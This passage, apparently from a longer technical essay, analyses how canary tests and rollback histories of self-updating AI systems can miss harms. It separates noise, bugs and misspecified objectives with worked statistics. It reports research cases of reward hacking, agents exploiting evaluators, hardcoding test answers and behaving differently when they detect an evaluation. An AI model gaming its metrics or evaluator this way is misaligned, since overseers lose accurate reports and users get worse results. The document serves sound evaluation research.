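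A fault can also be common in one situation but rare overall. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change in March 2026 that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use because the fault affected only these sessions. Two unrelated changes also made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.

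A canary comparison leaves out harm to people who are in neither of the two customer groups being compared. Suppose a support agent starts forwarding difficult tickets to a partner company. Its own customers may be satisfied while the partner's staff, who are in neither group, are overwhelmed.

Google points out that a bad canary can also harm the control group, because the two versions often share databases, caches or other machinery. With an agent, the harm could spread through long-term memory if the new version writes a misleading note that the old version later reads. If half of the harm leaks across, the measured difference halves, and detecting it takes roughly four times as much traffic. If both groups get equally worse, there is no difference to detect. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets as well as comparing the groups.

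A canary can miss small declines that add up. Suppose ten updates each raise the failure rate by 0.02 percentage points. Together they raise it from 1.0% to 1.2%, the increase that the canary of 43,000 requests was designed to catch. But each update would set off an alarm only about 5% of the time, so all ten would probably pass. At five updates a day, the failure rate would reach 1.2% in two days.

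In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They simulated updates to a diagnostic program and measured the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. The approval rule allowed a drop of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved, so every update was acceptable compared with the previous version. But each consecutive pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

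Comparing each update only with the original version would let a program that has improved lose all its gains and still pass. That policy had the worst error of those tested in a second simulation, where the updates alternately improved and declined. Feng and colleagues got better results by comparing each update with every version approved so far and limiting the total number of mistaken approvals. To do this, a self-updating system would have to keep old versions working so that new ones could be compared with them.

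A canary can't detect a harm that none of its metrics cover. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction four days after release. If the drop was from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it reliably with separate samples would take about 3,800 tasks per version, so even the right evaluation might have missed the drop if it used too few tasks. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

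### When a metric improves because the product got worse

More traffic, longer trials and extra metrics can all help a canary detect these faults, but they do not help when the canary measures its metric accurately and the metric improves because the product has become worse.

Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Two of Bing's top long-term goals were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. During the experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

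A canary that checks only whether these metrics have fallen would pass the bug at almost any sample size. Many self-updating systems have a stricter gate that requires an improvement, but here a larger sample makes the outcome worse. Suppose that users make an average of 20 queries a month, with a standard deviation of 40, and that a similar bug raises the average to 22. The gate accepts a change if queries per user rise significantly at the 5% level:

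| Users in each group | Chance of accepting the bug |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 94% |
| 20,000 | 99.9% |

With 1,000 users, the gate usually rejects the bug, but only because noise hides the rise in queries. With 20,000 users, it accepts the bug almost every time, and the history shows a large, precise and statistically significant gain. More data will not remove the gain, because queries really did rise. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 also had favourable A/B tests.

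Engineers could instead make the canary stop for any large movement in a metric, up or down. A 30% jump in revenue after a change to search results is strange enough to investigate. In a self-updating system, however, each change is an attempt to raise the score, so this rule would also stop the best changes. A harmful change that raised the score by a believable 2% would still get through.

Faulty measurement can have a similar effect. In another of Kohavi and colleagues' experiments, extra code made a search page slightly slower, yet users appeared to click more. When a new page loaded, some browsers discarded some of the messages that recorded clicks, and the delay gave more messages time to arrive. The engineers could recognise this fault because Internet Explorer did not discard the messages, so the apparent increase came from other browsers.

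To find a better metric for Bing, Kohavi and colleagues split the total number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries depend only on sessions per user and queries per session. A better search engine should bring people back for more sessions and, as long as they find what they want, require fewer queries per session. Suppose a bug reduces sessions per user from 10 to 9.5 and increases queries per session from 2.0 to 2.4. Queries per user rise from 20 to 22.8, or 14%, although both measures have worsened. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments.

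Sessions per user is a better proxy but is harder to measure. Most metrics become more precise as an experiment goes on, but with sessions per user, the differences between people grow as the data accumulate. At Bing, its relative precision hardly changed over 31 days. Detecting a small fall therefore takes more users, because running the experiment longer barely helps. A self-updating system with few users may have to choose between a metric like queries, which produces a clear result quickly, and one like sessions per user, which might never produce one.

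## What pattern would a misspecified objective leave in the record?

Bing's engineers knew about the bug in their search results, so they could tell that the rise in queries was a bad sign. Someone reading a rollback history has only a list of accepted changes, some of which later turned out badly. A gate will accept some bad changes even if its proxy is well chosen, so the reader needs to know how many to expect with a good proxy, and how the bad changes would look different if the proxy were at fault.

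### How many accepted changes are harmful?

Suppose that each proposed change raises the measured proxy by x (the proxy gain) and improves what people want by y (the intended gain). Both gains are jointly normal with mean zero, so half of all proposals lower the proxy and half, not necessarily the same ones, do harm. Their correlation r is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. The gate accepts every change with x above zero.

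To find the share of accepted changes with y below zero, measure both gains in units of their standard deviations. Then

y = r x + √(1 − r²) z

where z is a standard normal variable independent of x. Now plot each proposal as a point (x, z). The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction, so a wedge with its tip at the centre contains a share of the points proportional to its angle. Accepted changes fill the half of the plane where x is positive, an angle of π. The harmful ones among them fill a wedge between the lines x = 0 and y = 0, and its angle is arccos(r). Dividing one angle by the other gives

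harmful share = arccos(r)/π = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation r | Harmful share of accepted changes |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 56% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, about one in seven of the changes the gate accepts is harmful, and by symmetry the same share of those it rejects would have helped.

A low correlation r between measured and intended gains can come from a bad proxy or from a bad measurement of a good one. If ρ is the correlation between the true proxy gain and the intended gain, and k is the fraction of the variance in measured gains that isn't noise, then r = ρ√k. Suppose a "noisy agent" uses the intended objective as its proxy (ρ = 1), but its test is so small that k is only 0.09. Its r is then 0.3. A "misdirected agent" has the same r if its test is perfectly precise (k = 1) but its proxy correlates with the intended objective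 at only 0.3. For both agents, 40% of accepted changes are harmful. If people found and undid every harmful change, the two agents would have the same rollback rate, so a high rollback rate alone doesn't show that the objective is misspecified.

In practice, noise can lead a system to keep many bad edits. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used a separate language model to suggest edits to the prompts of small language models, and kept any edit that raised the small model's score on 40 questions with known answers. When one large improvement was available, 10% to 33% of the kept edits were harmful on 120 new questions. When no real gain was available, 72% to 100% of the kept edits brought no improvement.

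In the model, noise can pull r towards zero but cannot make it negative, so a harmful share above 50% would seem to rule out noise as the explanation. In *R² Flow*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such a share in a system that edits its own library of skills. When the evidence for each edit came from the training reward, 25 of 44 accepted edits (57%) raised the reward but lowered a separately verified score. When the evidence came from independent checks, 33 of 37 accepted edits raised the verified score. The rest of the system was the same, so the reward-based evidence probably caused the harm.

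Without such a comparison, a harmful share above 50% is less conclusive, because real proposals are often worse than those in the model. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and found that, after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were improvements. If both gains average one standard deviation below zero, the harmful share at r = 0.9 rises from 14% to about 27%. Poor proposals and a noisy gate could together make most changes harmful.

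### Why accepted gains look too large

A change is more likely to pass the gate when test error raises its score, so the measured gains of accepted changes are too large on average. This selection bias is called the winner's curse. Suppose that a change lowers accuracy by three points and that the test's error has a standard deviation of three points. The change has a 16% chance of passing. When it does pass, the error averages 4.6 points in its favour, so the logged gain averages about 1.6 points.

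Over a long run, luck alone can make scores appear to improve substantially. The earlier calculation for Karpathy's chart gave about four accepted changes out of 83 from chance alone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, also calculate the size of the apparent gain. If a loop tries 99 useless changes, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the final score will exceed the starting score by an average of 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of two points, the score would rise by an average of five points without any real improvement in the system.

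In Hu and Tang's main experiment, loops that used the same 16 test items throughout finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 held-out items (items that played no part in selection). With 256 test items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Some loops started from an instruction that was already good. For those with 16 items, on a task of sorting questions by type, the average reported gain was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2. Most of the reported gain was luck. The pattern resembles reward hacking, but both figures used the same scoring rule and only the items differed.

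### Measuring the proxy again

Repeating the measurement makes it easy to tell the noisy agent from the misdirected agent. If measured gains have a standard deviation of five points, both agents' accepted changes show an average gain of 4.0 points. On a second, independent test of the same changes, the average drops to about 0.4 points for the noisy agent but stays at 4.0 for the misdirected agent.

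The test therefore has three steps:

1. Choose some accepted changes, including any that people later rolled back.
2. Run the versions before and after each change on fresh tasks, with the gate's own scoring rule.
3. Compare the same two versions on an outside measure.

A proxy gain that vanishes suggests noise, while one that holds as the outside measure falls suggests misspecification. Individual changes need to be examined as well as the average, because a misspecified proxy can still do some good overall. For the misdirected agent, 40% of accepted changes do harm, but the average accepted change is a slight improvement.

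The old version needs to be measured again too, since its recorded score may have been lucky. Even an unchanged model can appear to learn and forget. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 200 maths problems twice, taking one answer to each problem per run, with the usual source of randomness switched off. In the second run, the model failed nine problems it had solved before and solved six it had failed. When they judged each problem by 128 sampled answers instead, the first count fell to one and the second to zero.

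Fresh tasks matter because some gains appear only on particular test items. The verse numbers that Codex hardcoded in the Quran experiment would probably have kept helping on the original recordings every time the researchers repeated the test, but would have been useless on new ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) warns that repeated use of one fixed benchmark often leads to false promotions and worse performance in deployment.

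When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items, the average overstatement of gains disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about six points, as much as a typical gain. They calculate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. A long history helps because the gains can be averaged. If each of 30 accepted changes had its own 64 fresh tasks and a similar error, their average gain would be accurate to about one point.

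Some systems already collect part of this evidence. *AgentAssemble* (2026) describes a loop for agents that assemble 3D models with moving parts. The loop reruns the current best version every round and pools the results, so an accepted change gets new measurements for as long as it remains the best. A rejected candidate that comes close gets three more sessions per object and a second decision. This happened once, and the candidate was rejected again. Chen and colleagues also cite a system called Athanor, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

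*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows a gain that lasts even though correctness does not improve. A language model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers and then trained on those judgements. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% and stayed near 90% when Zhou extended the training to five rounds, but the share of correct answers remained at about 20%. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, the inflation disappeared, so the judge's reward was responsible. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning, and the gap was much smaller when the model could reason.

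The outside measure also must not share the gate's mistakes. Zhou showed the model's wrong answers to judges from three model families, and the judges unanimously accepted 55% of them. Chen and colleagues use a coefficient λ for the fraction of the gate's bias that the outside measure shares. The outside measure then overstates the real gain by λ times the rise in the bias. If a change gains eight points at the gate, seven of them from the gate's bias, and λ is 0.6, the outside measure shows a gain of 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.2 points.

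A misspecified proxy does not always lower the outside measure, so a reader who looks only for a fall can miss the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training programming models with tests that let some wrong programs pass. The tests gave 8.4 points of extra reward, and about half of the undeserved reward went to code that was actually wrong, but the models' ability on held-out tasks did not measurably change.

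### Other causes of a bad change

An ordinary bug and a misspecified objective can both produce a proxy gain that holds while an outside measure falls. Repairing the damage helps distinguish them, because if removing the harm also removes the gain, the proxy was rewarding the harm. In the invented support-agent log, shortening the overlong policy quotations fixed the replies without lowering the score. The rule that closed tickets after an hour can't be fixed without losing the gain, because closing tickets early was what raised the score.

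Conditions can also change after an update has passed its test. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines agents that write notes for themselves while working through a series of tasks. Shuffling the tasks turned an expected improvement of 1.5% into a decline of 4.5%, although the scoring had not changed. If customers or tasks change in a similar way, the old version may do just as badly as the new one.

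Finally, an agent may interfere with the evaluator or exploit a flaw in its code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one inflated score can make a bad program the parent of many later ones. In its system, Vesper, a separate agent inspects the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and candidates suspected of cheating cannot become parents.

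| Cause | Proxy gain on fresh tasks | Outside measure | Effect of undoing or repairing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shrinks or vanishes | May move either way | A rollback hardly affects the average proxy score |
| Misspecified objective | Holds | Often falls | Removing the harm also removes the gain |
| Ordinary bug | Usually holds | Falls | A repair removes the harm and keeps the gain |
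| Changed environment | Holds on old tasks but may vanish on current ones | May fall for the old version too | A rollback may not help |
| Tampered evaluator | Vanishes with a clean copy of the evaluator | Flat or falling | Restoring the evaluator removes the gain |

Several of these causes can occur in the same history. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran a 123-round loop in which coding agents rewrote the skills of a simulated kitchen robot. The robot never managed its main task, putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. When Wang re-ran the test cases in which the old and new skills had given different results, nearly half of the differences did not recur, so noise was part of the problem. The objective was also misspecified. For much of the run, the evaluator counted a position as reachable if it was within a fixed distance of the arm's base,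 and the agent learned to park the robot at exactly that distance. Hundreds of recorded successes lie within a millimetre of the limit, but the grasps that followed could not reach their objects.

The evaluator also often recorded failures under the wrong heading. When the arm stopped short, it recorded "no grasp contact", which was true, and the agent then tried to improve the grasp. A reader who sorted Wang's history by recorded reason would have found a grasping problem, but the fault was in how the robot moved.

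### Signs in the history

A late rollback by itself indicates only that the gate missed something, which might have been a bug or a lucky score. It is more informative if the log records what the change did to users and whether that same behaviour raised the proxy.

A misspecified proxy keeps rewarding the same kind of harm, so the rolled-back changes may share a direction. Suppose seven of ten late rollbacks removed changes that made an agent's replies shorter. If 70% of all accepted changes shortened replies, seven is the number we would expect by chance. If only 20% did, seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand histories. A shared direction among accepted changes may only reflect where the agent looked for improvements. In Wang's run, almost all accepted changes concerned perception, because perception was the first step of every task and more than half of the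 attempts at the fridge task failed there.

**The same behaviour may also return through different code**. Rolling back a change leaves the reward for the behaviour in place, so a later search can find another way to produce it, as the help desk could with next month's script. This sign is ambiguous too, because in Wang's history a missing ability and lost requests kept the same idea coming back. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was on top, and the agent could edit only the code around them. It kept adding geometric rules for finding "the top shelf", until one skill contained 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. It also requested a better model round after round because the harness had lost its earlier requests.

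**Rollback risk that rises with proxy gain** is a more surprising sign, because the simple model implies the opposite. At r = 0.3, a change that gains half a standard deviation on the proxy has a 44% chance of being harmful, compared with 26% for a gain of two standard deviations. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, has little effect when the distributions are bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that, when the goal and the proxy's error are both normal, the goal and the proxy become uncorrelated among the very highest-scoring options, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls such a case "benign" because pushing the proxy up still pushes the goal up, provided that the goal varies more than the error.

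A few exploits can reverse the trend. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals exploit the test and gain seven points each, while the other 980 have gains centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points. Only about one of those 980 will gain more than six points, so nearly all the changes with gains above six points will be exploits. But large gains can also be risky for reasons unrelated to exploits. They may come from large changes, which break more things, or from the smallest and noisiest tests. People may also examine changes with large gains more closely and so find more of their faults.

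A widening gap between the gate's score and a held-out score may be a sign that a system is drifting away from its goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used such a gap to measure reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for data files to an operating system. Tests that the agents could see checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. In several settings, the gap widened as the agents searched for longer. It was also larger for weaker models, which suggests another explanation, because an agent that tried to connect the features and failed would leave the same gap.

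Noise also produces a widening gap. In Hu and Tang's loops, the gate's score exceeded held-out accuracy by a growing margin during the first generations, even though the scoring rule was the same. The margin shrank when they used more test items. Enlarging the gate's test set should therefore close a gap due to luck but not one due to a bad scoring rule. Few histories contain the data needed to compare the two scores. Of 90 studies of self-improving systems that Chen and colleagues examined, only 10 reported both kinds of score for the same rounds. Reading the code may be quicker. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy. A language model that inspected the solutions caught the clear cases well, and adding held-out tests helped only a little.

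**Rejected changes that would have helped** are the counterpart of harmful changes that passed. Finding them requires testing changes the system discarded. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, did this for a data-science agent, generating 96 candidate changes with each of three methods. On separate audit tasks, 26% to 39% of the candidates met a target for fixing failures without disturbing too much else, but the gate had accepted only two of the 288.

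This gate had too little evidence, and its objective was not necessarily wrong. It rejected one candidate with an estimated gain of 14.6 percentage points from tasks that the agent had been failing. With only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 points, below the 5 that the gate required. Later runs supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points. If the proxy had been misspecified against this change, the change would have scored poorly on both this test and a larger one. Wang's gate rejected useful partial fixes because it required a fix to succeed in 60% of the recorded failures. Most problems had only one or two recorded cases, so a fix that worked in one of two was always rejected.

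### An illustrative calculation

Each sign is weak evidence by itself, and its weight depends on how often the rival causes would produce it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a system has had ten late rollbacks and that six of them undid behaviour that the proxy rewards. Before looking at the history, a reader puts the probability of a misspecified objective at 10%. The reader expects 70% of late rollbacks to undo rewarded behaviour if the objective is misspecified and 20% if the causes are ordinary faults. If the rollbacks are independent, the likelihood ratio is

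(0.7⁶ × 0.3⁴) / (0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴) ≈ 36

In other words, the observed pattern is about 36 times as probable under misspecification. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The answer changes quickly with the figure for ordinary faults:

| Rollbacks that undo rewarded behaviour under ordinary faults | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 80% |
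| 30% | 5.4 | 38% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.98 | 10% |

At 50%, the history is uninformative. That figure is quite plausible because the gate accepts only changes that raise the proxy, so nearly every accepted change contains something the proxy rewards. A stricter definition would make the count more useful. A reader could include a rollback among the six only if adding back the harmful behaviour, without the rest of the change, raises the score on fresh tasks. Ordinary bugs would rarely meet that condition.

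The 10% prior needs a reason too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking fell in one lineage of agents that the researchers selected by a numeric grade. On 38 programming cases of a kind that the selection had not used, the rate fell from 55% in the starting agent to 32% in a later one, compared with 39% in an agent that people had designed. One lineage and 38 cases cannot settle whether selecting agents by a number makes them cheat more, but they count against assuming a high prior merely because a system optimises a score.

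The calculation also treats the ten rollbacks as independent evidence. If the six rollbacks removed one exploit that kept returning in different code, multiplying their probabilities would count the same discovery six times. Counting it once leaves one suspicious rollback and four ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.07, and the probability of misspecification falls below 1%. That probability is too low, because it ignores the exploit's repeated return, which is itself a sign of misspecification. To account for this, a reader would have to estimate separately how often an ordinary fault would return in the same way.

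## Why can the record alone not identify the objective, and what would help?

In the invented history with ten late rollbacks, more rollbacks would have helped a reader choose between the two explanations. But other explanations predict the same record no matter how long it gets. To tell those apart, developers need evidence that an ordinary log never contains, and they can get some of it only by experimenting with the system's past changes.

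### Different objectives, same decisions

A reader can often look up the gate's formula. But the formula does not show which behaviour earns a high score, and a system that updates its weights may have learned a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a support agent's gate rewards solving customers' problems or merely getting customers to stop writing. The score of a change might be any mixture of the two:

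score = w₁ × (rise in problems solved) + w₂ × (rise in customers who stop writing)

On the ordinary test tickets, customers stop writing exactly when the agent has solved their problem, so the two rises are always equal. Each change's score is therefore (w₁ + w₂) times that shared rise, and the decisions show only that w₁ + w₂ is positive. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or even −1 and 2, which penalise solving problems, would all produce the same decisions. Testing more changes on these tickets would not distinguish between them.

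| Change | Test tickets | Problems solved | Customers who stop writing | Score for solving problems | Score for stopping the writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Ordinary | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Slower search | Ordinary | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ask for the same details again | Impatient customers | −3 | +5 | −3 | +5 |

The third test uses customers who give up easily, a case where the two objectives lead to different decisions about the change. A gate that accepts this change cannot be rewarding solved problems alone.

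Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, has faced this difficulty from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions (numerical goals) under which an observed behaviour is optimal, and found that the set can be large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviours equally good. They suggested picking the reward that most favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives, but this gives no evidence that the chosen reward is the true one.

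Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards cannot be distinguished using each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Roughly speaking, adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving does not change which behaviour the reward favours, so a developer who only wants the best behaviour need not know which version is true. The ambiguity matters more if conditions change. For many kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward can take any value wherever actions have different consequences in the new setting. The proof assumes that a reward may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

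The remedy is to vary the conditions until the candidate objectives lead to different choices, as they do with the impatient customers in the table. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can identify its reward almost completely, under certain assumptions about how the agent chooses. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two small grid worlds that contain the same two kinds of square in different layouts. A reward learned in one world works in both, but a reward learned in the other may fail when the layout changes.

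Larian and colleagues also built an algorithm that chooses environments by how much new information each one adds. On six-by-six grids, it needed only four to seven environments on average, depending on the type of feedback. The learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in environments it had not used. The same amount of feedback spread at random gave worse results. The teacher in these experiments knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so an audit of a real system would probably need more.

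The emergency stop, one type of feedback they tested, resembles a rollback. It shows that halting was better than continuing, but not what would have been best. Emergency stops generally narrowed down the reward less than the other types of feedback did. But in a world with lava, they did better than randomly chosen comparisons, because most stops came just before the agent stepped into the lava. Rollbacks may likewise reveal a lot about one dominant danger and little about anything else.

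New test conditions help only if the system behaves under them as it would in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that good behaviour during an evaluation is compatible with many underlying objectives if the system can detect the evaluation. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. Developers should therefore make some unusual test cases look like normal traffic.

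A reader who cannot rule out every rival objective can still report which ones remain. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over a language model's possible objectives and update it with each batch of evidence. The distribution should narrow as evidence arrives, and they treat any widening as a warning of conflicting data or wrong assumptions. However, the distribution covers only objectives that the chosen features can express. If the features do not distinguish a solved problem from a silent customer, the estimate can become very precise without showing which of the two the objective rewards.

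### Whose aims does a rollback reveal?

A late rollback reflects what somebody noticed, cared about and had the authority to change. Suppose two companies run the same support agent with the same gate, but one tracks reopened tickets and the other tracks refunds. The first company will roll back changes that made the agent close tickets too early, and the second will roll back changes that made it grant refunds too freely. Someone reading the two histories might conclude that the agents had developed different faults, although both had accepted the same changes. Neither history would contain a rollback for wrong advice that customers believed.

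Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a decision-maker by a reward R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so the observer cannot rule out any reward without assuming something about the planner. For example, a manager who removes the one-hour ticket rule may want to help customers and be good at it, or could, in principle, want to annoy them and get every decision backwards.

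Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner makes the explanation barely longer, and one of the simplest explanations is that the manager has no goals and follows a fixed rule. Watching the manager in more situations may not help either, so this problem is worse than the ambiguity about the support agent, which the impatient customers resolved.

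An observer therefore has to make assumptions about how people behave. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that most methods rely on one of three standard models of behaviour, the simplest of which assumes that people always choose the best option. A team that reads only complaints does not fit that model, because it will consistently miss harms nobody complains about.

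Developers can make better assumptions if the log records who ordered each rollback and what evidence that person had. They can also ask several groups, such as customers, support staff and security engineers, to judge the agent's behaviour before and after a sample of changes. The sample should include changes that stayed in place, and the judges should not know which ones those are. If support staff object to a change that managers kept, they may have found a harm that the managers overlooked or did not mind.

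### When the gate and the rollback use the same measure

The noisy agent measures the right proxy badly and the misdirected agent measures the wrong proxy precisely, but 40% of the changes each accepts are harmful. Suppose developers roll back a change only if a second test with the same proxy shows a loss. For the noisy agent, two independent tests of the same change have a correlation of just 0.09, so arccos(0.09)/π, or 47%, of its accepted changes look worse the second time and are rolled back. The misdirected agent's second test always agrees with the first, so it has no rollbacks even though its objective is wrong.

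An outside measure would reveal the harmful changes in both systems, but repeatedly using it to select versions gradually makes it less reliable. Its scores for the selected versions also tend to be too high because of the winner's curse, and an agent that sees the results can tailor new proposals to the measure's test cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer one way to calculate the cost of this reuse. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, each of which might lead the agent to a different next proposal. The test set has to be large enough to give accurate results for all of those proposals. By a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, the number of test cases that keeps every measured score within ε of its true value, with 95% confidence, is

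n = ln(2m/0.05) / (2ε²)

where m is the number of proposals that the agent might test. If ε is five percentage points, the requirements are:

| How the agent uses the test set | Possible proposals (m) | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 1 | 740 |
| 20 proposals fixed in advance | 20 | 1,340 |
| 20 proposals, each chosen after seeing the earlier yes-or-no answers | About 1 million | 3,510 |

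Exact scores reveal more than yes-or-no answers, so they would use up the test set faster.

Developers can keep an outside measure useful for longer by releasing less information about it. In Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, an analyst checks whether a result on the training data also holds on a reserved set (the holdout). If the two results agree closely, the analyst receives only a confirmation; otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added. The number of checks the holdout can support grows exponentially with its size, as long as not too many of them expose a false result.

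*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a similar method for competition leaderboards. The method publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The same increase raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 26%.

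*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* tests this approach on a language model that spent 200 rounds improving a program for classifying forest land. It compares ordinary gates with one that reveals only its decisions and makes each new test stricter to allow for every history of decisions that could have led to it. With 2,000 reused examples, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by ordinary gates brought no gain on new data. The stricter gate accepted no such changes in 30 runs. It improved the program's accuracy by 7.02 percentage points with about three accepted changes per run, while the best ordinary gate improved it by 7.04 points with 13 changes.

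Reuse did little damage to the final result in that experiment, since the best ordinary gate overstated its total gain by only 0.43 points. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also discusses why reuse often does less harm than worst-case theory suggests. But when agents could see individual validation examples and were told to push the score hard, they found tricks that worked only on those examples. Developers who show an agent only "keep" or "undo" can probably reuse an outside measure many times. Keeping a second set of cases sealed until a final check is still prudent, as the competition site Kaggle does for its final rankings.

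These methods keep a measured score accurate, but they do not help if the outside measure shares the gate's mistakes, for example by also counting any closed ticket as resolved.

### Testing past changes at random

A strict gate can make a history look cleaner while rejecting many good changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared gates for a self-improving agent over 30 rounds, using three benchmarks and two language models. One gate accepted any update that raised the validation score, and 45.6% of the updates it accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 2.8% for their own gate, TRUST. TRUST also achieved the highest average final gain, although it accepted only 11% to 21% of the updates that would have helped, while the simple gate accepted 38% to 60%.

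An ordinary log cannot show these missed opportunities because it contains no later outcomes for rejected changes. Developers can get this evidence by testing a random sample of rejected changes in isolation, on copies of real tasks and without access to customers or shared memory. They need to test each change on the version the agent proposed it for, since later changes may have made it redundant.

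Near misses are worth testing at a higher rate than other rejected changes, but the results then need weighting. Suppose a history contains 1,000 rejected changes, of which 100 are near misses. Developers test 50 near misses and find that 20 help, then test 45 of the other 900 and find that nine help. In the combined sample, 29 of 95 changes (31%) help, but near misses are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 220 helpful changes in the whole history, or 22%. If many of the helpful changes make the agent ask a follow-up question, for example, the proxy may be penalising that behaviour.

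Accepted changes need random tests too, because a single entry in the record may cover several changes. If a release contains eight edits and complaints rise, a rollback removes all eight without showing which one caused the complaints. People also tend to undo the changes they suspect, so an unsuspected harmful change can stay in place for months.

To avoid this bias, developers can pick accepted changes at random, undo each one separately in a copy of the current version, and compare the copy with the original on an outside measure. If removal helps for 12 of 60 changes and each comparison is precise, about 20% of accepted changes are now harmful, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 30%. Developers should leave out security fixes and other changes that are dangerous to remove, and list these exclusions in the log.

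Undoing one change measures its effect only while the other changes remain in place. In the invented support-agent log, the agent first added policy quotations and later shortened them. Undoing only the second change would bring back replies that break off mid-sentence, so the shortening would look very valuable. Undoing both would show whether customers needed the quotations.

Randomly undoing an update is much harder when it changed the model's weights, because developers generally have to retrain the model without that batch of data. If they expect to compare the model with and without the new data, they can train both versions from the start.

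### Harms that arrive late

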